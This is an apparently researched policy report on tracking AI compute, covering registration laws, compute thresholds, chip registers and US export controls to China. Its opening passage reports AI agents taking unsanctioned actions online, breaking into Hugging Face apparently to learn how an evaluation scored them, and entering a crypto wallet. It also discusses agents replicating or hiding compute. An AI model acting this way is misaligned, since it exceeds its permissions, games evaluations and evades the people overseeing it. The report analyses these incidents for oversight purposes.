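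An agent with a 60% success rate on separate tasks would replicate itself less often than that, because it would have to complete all the steps. If replication took four independent steps and the agent had a 60% chance at each, it would succeed 13% of the time, and less often if one step was much harder than the rest. Know-your-customer checks seem to have been such a step in 2025. Open weights remove another hard step, since an agent could download a capable model instead of stealing its own weights.

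Agents in these tests are told to acquire resources, so the results do not show how often agents would try to do so unprompted. A UK AISI test from July 2026 comes closer to measuring this. In 10 of 122 runs (about 8%, with a 95% interval from roughly 4% to 15%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet. The rate applies to that set-up, and an unsanctioned action may be far less serious than an attempt to obtain compute.

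Agents have also gained access to other people's systems outside such tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face and found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation scored them. In another case, Qazinform reported that an OpenAI research model got into a cryptocurrency wallet using a publicly known recovery phrase. A model could use cryptocurrency to rent chips, but the report gives no evidence that this one did.

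No publicly documented incident shows agents gaining compute and keeping it after people tried to remove them. This is limited reassurance, because an agent that succeeded in hiding would not be in the public record.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

All the published estimates of the lag compare open models with closed models that outsiders could test. Developers sometimes hold back their most capable systems for safety or commercial reasons. For example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and has no score for it. If a company used a new model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model four months behind the public frontier would be seven months behind that company.

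Outsiders may also want to check the company itself. Stix and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that developers could use advanced models internally for long periods, including to speed up their own research, while the public knew little about them. Counting the company's chips would not expose this, because the same chips can run a released model for customers or an unreleased one for staff.

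Outside evaluators depend mostly on the access a developer gives them. UK AISI and CAISI could measure the full abilities of closed American models because they had versions without the usual safeguards. With Kimi K3, they ran only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based its overall cyber score on a single benchmark. Even with good access, evaluators test one version at one time. They would not learn of a stronger model the developer had not mentioned, or of later training that changed the tested version.

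Capability tests also don't cover what staff or agents do with a model inside the company. An evaluator would need records of internal use and a list of the models in service to check that. A developer can refuse to provide these unless a law or contract requires it. METR's investigation gave outsiders an unusually detailed view of agents' messages and reasoning, but only after the agents had broken into another company.

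## What registration and reporting laws reveal

Several governments now require AI developers to disclose some information that outside evaluators would otherwise have to request. Most of these disclosures concern companies and models. From them, an overseer can learn who is training large models and, in the EU, how much computation a model took, but not how many chips the developer holds or where they are.

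| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who must report | What they report | Checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission can enforce it since August 2 | Providers of models with high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP | Notice within two weeks, then risk assessments and serious incidents | AI Office can demand documents and test models; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
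| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, model reports, incidents within 15 days | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027; registration portal open | Same thresholds as California | Same framework and model reports, incidents within 72 hours, ownership statement | New state office and attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
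| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large AI developers | Similar to California | Independent audits of compliance |
| China's filing rules | In force since 2023 | Public generative AI services that could sway opinion; no compute threshold | Security assessment and details of the algorithm | Cyberspace Administration; corrections, fines or suspension of the service |

The American laws overlap heavily. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that New York adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' safety frameworks and model reports as identical. Illinois mainly adds audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

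China's system regulates services offered to the public, so a laboratory that trained a very large model without offering it to anyone would have nothing to file, however many chips it used.

### From planned run to notification in the EU

Suppose a developer reserves 10,000 H100s for 60 days to train a model that it plans to sell in Europe. At 40% utilisation, the run would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 29 days and finish at about 2 × 10^25. The EU AI Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya explains that developers can know before training ends because they allocate compute in advance. This developer arguably knew when it reserved the chips, so it might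 have to notify the Commission before the run began.

The developer can attach arguments that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer must prove this, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. The model then goes on a public list, subject to protection for trade secrets. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the duties that follow, including assessing and reducing risks, reporting incidents and protecting the model against cyberattack.

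If the developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model itself once it becomes aware of it. It can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. A developer that objects must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and needs new reasons.

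All of this depends on someone noticing the model. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes a confidential tool for whistleblowers. Businesses that build on a model can also file complaints about its developer, but a model with no customers won't draw such complaints. The Act does not normally apply to a model that is trained outside Europe and never offered there.

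### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), and AP reported that the office was adding 38 staff. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests for information to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29.

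Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the Commission. In the first, it asked about security, independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not initially name the recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission sent the second set to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

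On October 11, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It noted that a request does not establish a violation.

The second set of requests was easy to target because anyone can see that a company has not published a summary. A missing notification is much harder to spot, because the AI Office needs its own estimate of a run to know that the developer should have reported it as above 10^25 FLOP. The requests made public so far mostly test whether known companies answer questions, and provide little evidence of whether the Commission can find a developer that stays silent.

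If answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict its sale in the EU. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on September 11, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. A recall would work for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but not for open weights that people had already downloaded.

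The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It would then rely less on developers' own test results, but it would still need to know a model existed before requesting it.

### New York's register

New York goes further than California by registering developers. In September, Governor Kathy Hochul announced that registration would start in November (Infobae, *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas*, 2026). The portal is now open, and according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the state directs large developers to register by January 1, 2027. The law takes effect that day, so a company that is still unregistered in December is not breaking it.

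The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a company to register its names, its main address, the addresses of its New York offices, its major owners and three contacts. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5%, while a listed company need only name owners of 50% or more. The statute does not mention chips, data centers or training runs, but it lets the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) decide what else the form must contain, so the office could perhaps ask for compute holdings without a new law.

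The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. A state spokesperson declined to tell The Paypers how enforcement against unregistered companies would work.

The quarterly reports that large developers must file may be more useful than the register. They summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, including unreleased ones. Current guidance gives companies 30 days after each quarter ends to file. DIGIT might therefore not learn for four months that a company had assessed an unreleased model on the first day of a quarter, but without the reports, outsiders might never learn of it.

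Incident reports cover fewer events than their name suggests. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave the law its final form, the theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied a model and only kept it, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition. Loss of control must also result in death or bodily injury to count. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. July's break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified only on that ground, if at all.

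The bill's penalties also cover fewer developers than its duties do. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue must publish basic reports on their models and report incidents, but the section that sets the fines of $1 million and $3 million mentions only violations by large developers.

### What a compute threshold catches

A fixed compute threshold will apply to more models each year as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that 103 to 306 released models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the range is 45 to 148 and the median is 81. When they made the forecast, in April 2025, the counts were about 30 and 2.

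Their method starts with the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of the 3.4-fold growth in a detailed forecast and the 6.3-fold growth in their historical data, with three times as much weight on the forecast. They assume that 40% of the total goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. The result depends heavily on how much of a year's compute the largest run takes. If it takes half, at most two models can be that large, compared with 20 if it takes 5%.

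The 90% ranges reflect uncertainty in these inputs but not every way the method could fail. The database includes only models notable for their cost, use, performance or influence, so the forecast probably misses some smaller ones, but it also counts some that will never be sold in Europe. The historical pattern ends in 2023, before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error after its initial training.

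Even so, regulators can use the forecast to estimate their workload. At the median forecast, there would be more than four models for each of the AI Office's 38 new staff. The Commission says the 10^25 threshold is "currently under review", and raising it would be the simplest way to shorten the list.

But a higher threshold would miss more of the capable models trained with little compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is already below the EU's threshold, and training it took about a seventeenth of the computation that would trigger the American laws. It is still above 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission treats a language model as general-purpose and some basic duties apply. But according to Arab48, open-source models can be exempt from part of the documentation if they do not pose systemic risk. Developers of efficient open-weight models may therefore have to report the least.

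Capability can also increase without a large initial training run. New York's law closes the most obvious gap by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the compute total. If a company downloaded a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and used another 2 × 10^25 to train it further, the total would apparently exceed 10^26. The company would need the original developer's figure to calculate that total, and many developers don't publish one.

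Training on a stronger model's answers is harder to account for. New York's definition does not count the compute used to train the stronger model, so a developer can get some of the benefit of a training run above the threshold without adding that run to its total.

Inference doesn't count towards the threshold either. A company could run one copy of a model or 10,000, and let each work on a problem for a minute or a week, without changing its legal status. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with a training run that falls below the threshold.

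### Compute, revenue and capability as triggers

These gaps are a reason not to treat a threshold as a measure of danger, but a threshold can still be a good first filter. A developer can calculate its training compute before a run, and a regulator can check the result against hardware records. Most companies that use AI never come near 10^25 FLOP and can ignore the rule. The European Commission has estimated that reaching that threshold costs tens of millions of euros, which is roughly consistent with rental prices. At 40% utilisation, an H100 would need about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations, which would cost $17.5 million at an assumed $2.50 an hour, excluding experiments and salaries.

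Revenue is even easier to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. A revenue threshold also limits the heaviest duties to companies that can afford them. But revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build. A start-up that had raised billions but sold nothing would escape New York's registration duty unless its affiliates had enough revenue, and so would a state laboratory with no sales. New York also applies its heaviest duties only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds, which narrows the law's reach. A rule that covered developers above either threshold would include a large company whose efficient model fell below the compute threshold, but it would also cover many companies that have trained nothing dangerous.

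A capability trigger is closest to what regulators care about. If a model can help an amateur make a weapon, it matters little how much it cost to train or whether its developer makes money. But someone must test the model first, usually with the developer's help, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. Even a successful result can mislead, since in Irregular's tests GLM-5.3 often drew on memorised code. Capability tests also come too late to give notice of a training run.

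The EU's procedure combines a capability test with a compute threshold fairly sensibly. Developers must notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, and a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. The Commission can exempt a model above the threshold or designate one below it. Enforcement is weaker below the threshold, where there is no such presumption. The developer of a small but capable model has to judge for itself whether the model qualifies, and the Commission would need other evidence to show that the developer should have notified it.

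Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would make a regulator's workload much more predictable. However, models would drop out of the rule as the frontier advanced, and one that could help make a biological weapon would still be just as dangerous after someone else trained a larger model. A moving threshold therefore suits rules about the race for the frontier better than rules about specific dangers.

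### Registers of chips, data centers and cloud customers

The United States briefly required companies to report on compute itself. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered training runs above 10^26 FLOP and, separately, the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that threshold takes about 100,000 H100 chips at their peak 16-bit rate. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

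The California and New York laws kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold, which identifies models, but not the duty to report clusters, which would have helped a government account for chips. Even the old duty would not have accounted for all chips, because a company could have put 50,000 H100s in each of several separate data centers without reporting any.

The most ambitious current proposal is the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that the plan would require chip factories, chip buyers and the data centers that house the chips to register and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centers that train models would have to enter basic facts, such as the size of each training run, in a public database and prove that they were running the code they claimed.

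Registering sellers and buyers separately would allow inspectors to check their records against each other, which they can't do with sales estimates. If a factory reported selling 100,000 chips to a company and the company registered only 90,000, an inspector would know to look for the other 10,000. Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposed registry would also record each transfer, preserving the history of a chip that changed hands several times.

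Registers still depend on honest entries. A buyer involved in smuggling would presumably register all 100,000 chips and leave them registered after they had gone. Inspectors would have to catch this, and the non-working servers in the Supermicro case show that a quick count might miss it. Companies would also have to report scrapped chips, or the register would gradually list more hardware that no longer existed. Chips bought before the register began would enter it only if their holders declared them.

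Malaysia has announced disclosure of GPU imports and power use. Neither figure is very informative alone, but comparing them could expose some false entries. If a site imports 10,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts each, Epoch AI's allowance for servers and networking implies that the site would draw about 17 MW when all the chips are busy. If it drew only 3 MW for months, the difference would need an explanation. The chips might be waiting for a grid connection, working below capacity, or no longer in the country. This comparison would be particularly useful in Malaysia because of the unexplained gap in its server trade with China, but it works only if the authorities collect both figures for the same site and check them.

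An overseer needs know-your-customer checks at cloud companies to identify tenants, because chip and data center registers do not identify them. The US Commerce Department proposed such checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies in January 2024, along with reports on certain large training runs, but the Biden administration left office without making the rule final. More recent checks under US export rules apply to particular chip sales.

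A general rule would need a size threshold, or every student who rented a chip for an afternoon would have to prove their identity. A threshold based only on the number of chips would not work well, because a customer could run a small cluster for longer. A threshold based on total chip-hours would avoid this, but rentals from different providers would have to be added up. Each reseller would also have to pass on its customers' identities, or the records would end with the first company in the chain.

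### Surveillance and business secrets

Critics of Plan A have called its chip rules Orwellian and a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten replies that governments already regulate medicines such as Xanax in much the same way, by registering and inspecting factories and pharmacies, and that few people would call the result a dystopia. The rules would apply to specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, not to phones or laptops. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of all such devices in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret.

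The comparison is persuasive for factories and large data centers, which are few, belong to big companies, and can be inspected while revealing little about private individuals. It is less persuasive for cloud customers, because customer checks would link named people to what they rent, much as the regulation of medicines includes a database of what individual patients receive. Astral Codex Ten answers that banks already identify their customers and report suspicious ones, but the familiarity of such checks does not show that people should accept more of them. A high size limit would be a better answer, because it would keep most individuals out of the records.

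Plan A also goes beyond registration. Its chips would eventually carry software that let either the United States or China shut them down remotely, and after 2030 companies could no longer train new open-weight models. Astral Codex Ten concedes that the ban would be a real loss of freedom and that a less idealistic government might adopt it without the plan's safeguards against concentrated power. A register is much easier to defend alone than as part of that package, since someone who opposes remote shutdown could consistently support a list of who owns the chips.

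Estimates of the burden on business are rough. Astral Codex Ten guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent and move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of the most heavily regulated American industries to the 95th. The blogger's own estimate was from the 40th to the 75th, while a chip expert he consulted said from the 20th to the 95th. He also acknowledges that the rules on medicines occasionally cause crippling shortages, which would do more harm in an industry already short of chips.

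Companies worry instead that their reports will reach competitors. New York addresses this by publishing very little. The public can see which developers have registered, but not their contacts, and the state's public records law does not cover incident reports or assessments of internal use. Developers can redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, as long as they describe and justify each redaction and keep the full version for five years. These rules protect companies reasonably well from casual disclosure, but outsiders must rely on DIGIT to notice a misleading report. The office's first annual summary, due in 2028, will contain only anonymised figures on incidents.

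Chip registers would be more sensitive than New York's list, because a thief or a hostile state could use the addresses and capacities to locate chips. One compromise would be to publish national totals and let only inspectors see individual sites. Outside researchers could then compare the totals with estimates of chip sales, though they could not check individual entries.

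## What export controls have limited

Chip registers are still mostly proposals, but export controls have restricted who can buy AI chips since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which sales need a licence and can refuse one. The controls have clearly changed which chips Chinese companies buy and where they run them. Their effect on the total compute available to those companies is much less certain, because a company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent it, smuggle it or buy a Chinese one instead.

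### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022, BIS restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) warned that enforcement would take a lot of resources and that the long-term effect would depend on whether other chipmaking countries adopted similar controls.

Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that fell just below the limits, and a year later BIS tightened the limits. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that BIS replaced a limit on the speed of connections between chips with one on performance density, a chip's performance relative to its area. BIS also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from moving chips through third countries. The new rules covered companies headquartered in China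 even if they bought chips elsewhere.

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. In May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Kharon, BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. For another eighteen months, companies in countries such as Singapore could import advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers.

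Exporters also seem to have been unsure whether they needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) said that sellers needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, even at its locations abroad. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted that nobody had established how many chips such companies had received over the previous year.

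The US administration loosened its rules on direct chip sales to China. It blocked Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 but allowed it again in July. In December it agreed to sales of the much faster H200, with a 25% fee for the US government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review and capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) lists further conditions, including that the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

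### The remote access rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, BIS published an interim final rule, which takes effect while the public can still comment. According to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions by using computers in third countries.

Under the main provision, anyone who sends advanced AI chips or servers to a foreign data center needs a licence if they know the site provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. According to National Law Review (2026), access through an intermediary also counts. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)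 adds that the rule also covers customers from other countries who train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one.

Separate sites count together if a network connects them and they operate as a single pool of computing power. The connection can be purely digital, so a provider cannot stay below the threshold just by spreading its servers across several buildings.

The seller must find out who rents the chips and obtain information about the data center's know-your-customer checks, including whether companies or people in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers. If the data center refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that BIS wants the ownership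 checks to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

The duty to get a licence continues after delivery. Suppose a data center in Japan buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, so the operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies to whoever holds the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. Suppliers must warn their customers of the duty, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Operators that already provide this much computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

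A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in the first five countries if their suppliers send BIS a monthly report on each shipment. The report must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and the TPP. These reports could become a partial chip register, but they will not record whether chips stayed where they were sent.

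The rule has large exceptions. It does not cover data centers in the United States, where most of the largest known AI sites are, so a Chinese company could rent from one without a licence under this rule. It also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The same chips could train a language model, and BIS would find it hard to check from abroad whether they had been used for that.

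The new rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and had supported a bill that would let it regulate such rentals. It now argues that part of the restriction has existed since 2023, because exports to a data center where a Chinese company uses more than half of the compute were always exports "for" that company. BIS advises companies that broke this older rule to report themselves. WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly supports every part of the new rule.

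### A threshold of about 758 chips

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,824, so the threshold corresponds to

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips*

At 40% utilisation, these chips could perform in a year

*758 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP*

This is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though BIS does not appear to have chosen the number for that reason. With 8-bit arithmetic, the same chips could pass that in about half a year. Even at 16 bits, they could match the training compute of Kimi K2.5 in a little over seven months, so a fairly capable model could be trained under the threshold.

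Newer hardware reaches the threshold with fewer chips. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* calculates that it takes 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or four racks of its GB300 system. By comparison, the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP, or roughly 1,700 chips, a year without a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. That allowance covered shipments, whereas the new threshold measures how much power customers can use.

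The rule now affects small providers. At the 2024 prices in Epoch AI's model, 758 H100s would cost about $19 million to $24 million. They would draw less than 1 MW, too little for satellite images to reveal the site. In its 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 MW, a threshold about thirteen times the power draw of these chips. The new rule thus targets sites that an overseer could find only through sales records and customer checks.

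The threshold is harder to apply when a customer divides its purchases. A company that rented slightly less than the limit from each of ten unconnected providers would have about 7,500 H100s, enough for nearly 10^26 FLOP in a year if it could use them together. If the company joined the sites into one system, BIS might treat them as linked. But each provider sees only its own contract, and each seller is responsible for what it knows about its own customer. BIS's interpretation of the 2023 rule covers small sites that mainly serve one Chinese company. Detecting other split rentals would require someone to add up rentals from different providers, as Seferis and Fist propose, and the new rule does not create a system for doing so.

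Law firms also describe the threshold differently. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the power a site provides to one restricted company, while WilmerHale refers to the access restricted companies receive at the site. Five Chinese start-ups that each rented 200 H100s at the same data center would exceed the threshold together but not individually. BIS may have to settle this before small providers can be sure whether they need a licence.

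### Licences approved and chips delivered

On the day the rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released confidential records of licence applications for sales to China. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS had approved 879,868 of them. That is about 26% of the chips requested.

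The approvals covered Nvidia's H200, which has about the same TPP as an H100, and AMD's MI325X, which has about a third more. Depending on the mix, the approved chips would provide between 0.88 million and 1.16 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that China had officially bought 1.12 million H100e by the end of 2025, so the licences could have come close to doubling that total.

Very few of the chips seem to have arrived. The records list the approved orders as "not shipped". In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia later stopped shipping H200s to China, and neither the company nor the government has published the number delivered. Counting the approved chips as Chinese compute would overstate China's stock by almost the full number approved.

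The US had already approved the sales, so we can't conclude that American controls kept the chips out. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that Chinese regulators were considering import limits and might require buyers to invest in Chinese chips as well. American conditions and the 25% fee may also have discouraged buyers. Public records do not show how much each of these mattered.

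The approvals also raise doubts about how BIS reviewed the buyers. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, together received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. But the Pentagon added all but Tencent to its list in June, after the approvals, according to RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records, Revealing Alice Huang* (2026). Companies on the list at the time of the approvals accounted for 150,000 chips, or 17%. This timing weakens the claim that BIS ignored the Pentagon's judgement, although it doesn't explain the approvals for Tencent.

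Every application described the risk of diversion as low. RedState, a conservative news site, reports that one was to sell 40,800 H200s to a Hong Kong company that the *New York Times* had linked to relatives of Megaspeed's former head. The link does not prove the company intended to divert the chips. But if applicants call every sale low-risk, their assessments can't help BIS decide which to examine.

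### Smuggled, domestic and rented compute

Licensed sales are only one way Chinese companies get compute. The available figures measure different things and overlap, so adding them would give a misleading total.

| Source of compute | Available figure | Main problem with the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Official purchases to the end of 2025, including Huawei chips | 1.12 million H100e | Estimated from sales, with no physical count |
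| Smuggling to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Depends heavily on an assumed detection rate |
| H200 and MI325X licences, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 chips | Approvals, with very few known deliveries |
| Huawei's output in 2025 | 200,000 to 800,000 chips | Outside estimates differ fourfold |
| Capacity rented abroad | No reliable total | Customers' identities are mostly private |

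The low estimate of Huawei's output may be weak evidence that export controls limited production. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* explains that a similar forecast of 200,000 chips assumed that Huawei's manufacturer had made that many the year before and that its capacity would not grow, so that forecast cannot show whether the controls prevented growth.

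Rented capacity could be as large as any of the other sources. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle and Google, and estimated that Malaysia had been adding about 3 GW of data center capacity over a few years. If a tenth of that ran AI chips for Chinese companies, at about 1 kW per H100e, that would be 300,000 H100e, or nearly half of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. The tenth is only an illustration, but rentals on that scale in one country are plausible. Until the November rule, much of this renting was apparently legal.

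### Did the controls reduce China's compute?

China's share of the world's AI compute has fallen since the controls began, but this is weak evidence that they worked. American companies have spent so heavily on data centers that China's share could have fallen even without the controls.

A better comparison is between the chips China bought and those it would have bought without export controls. The million or so H20s that Nvidia shipped to China in 2024 amounted to about 140,000 H100e. The same number of H100s would have provided about 860,000 H100e more. The true difference could be smaller, since the same budget might have bought fewer of the faster chips, or larger, since buyers might have spent more on a better product. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling that year, 159,000 H100e, would have made up less than a fifth of the 860,000.

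By this rough calculation, the controls removed far more compute than smuggling replaced, at least in 2024. Rentals may have replaced much of the rest. The controls also limited training more than they limited serving customers, which the H20 does relatively well.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor of a bill to prevent sales of more powerful chips, argues that the United States leads in AI largely because it has more computing power. Witnesses at the January hearing that Nextgov covered did not think China was about to overtake the United States, but they warned that better chips would strengthen its AI industry and its military. The controls may have slowed China's progress, though Chinese developers still release open models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The controls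 are probably better at limiting how many large models China can train and serve than at keeping it from having one.

Nvidia and AMD argue that tight controls help their Chinese competitors, because customers who cannot buy American chips have more reason to buy Huawei's and help improve them, and because Nvidia loses revenue it could spend on research. Chinese investors do seem enthusiastic about domestic chip companies. Shares in the chip designer Moore Threads rose by 500% when it went public in December 2025. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance and restricts foreign companies' access to the market as domestic ones improve. If Beijing limits H200 imports to support Huawei, selling more American chips may not do much to weaken Huawei. Controls on chip-making equipment also limit Huawei's growth,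 because it cannot meet extra demand if its manufacturer lacks the machines. The sellers' argument is therefore stronger against controls on chips alone than against the whole set of controls.

The Trump administration has tried a middle course by allowing sales of older chips under licence. It argues that these chips are generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026), but the H200 is only one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips and can train large modern models. The sales could keep Chinese developers dependent on American products, earn money for the government and preserve the American lead. The strategy is coherent but largely untested, because so few H200s have arrived. The administration has also used the controls in trade talks. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes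 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling the H20 restrictions a "negotiating chip". If the government might trade a control away, Chinese buyers have a reason to wait, while Chinese manufacturers still have a reason to invest.

The countries that now need licences can make a different complaint, that their data centers followed the rules in force when they bought their chips and that many of their customers have nothing to do with China. The American exemption also favors American cloud companies over local ones, which may have to wait for a licence to buy the same hardware. This is a strong objection, because an operator headquartered in the United States can still have Chinese customers, as Patel's remark about Oracle and Google illustrates. The end-use rule does, however, apply to American operators abroad.

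Diversion is also a real risk. The unexplained gap in Malaysia's server trade with China supports closer checks there, but it is not evidence about Brazil. Separately, Holland & Knight warn that chip designers in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" under the new manufacturing rules and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

### Inspectors and unfinished bills

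BIS can visit only a small fraction of the sites that the new rule could affect. A million H100e abroad would fill about 1,300 installations at the threshold. One inspector visiting two sites a week would need more than twelve years to see them all, and ten inspectors would need about fifteen months. The visits would also have to be thorough enough to detect replicas like those alleged in the Supermicro case.

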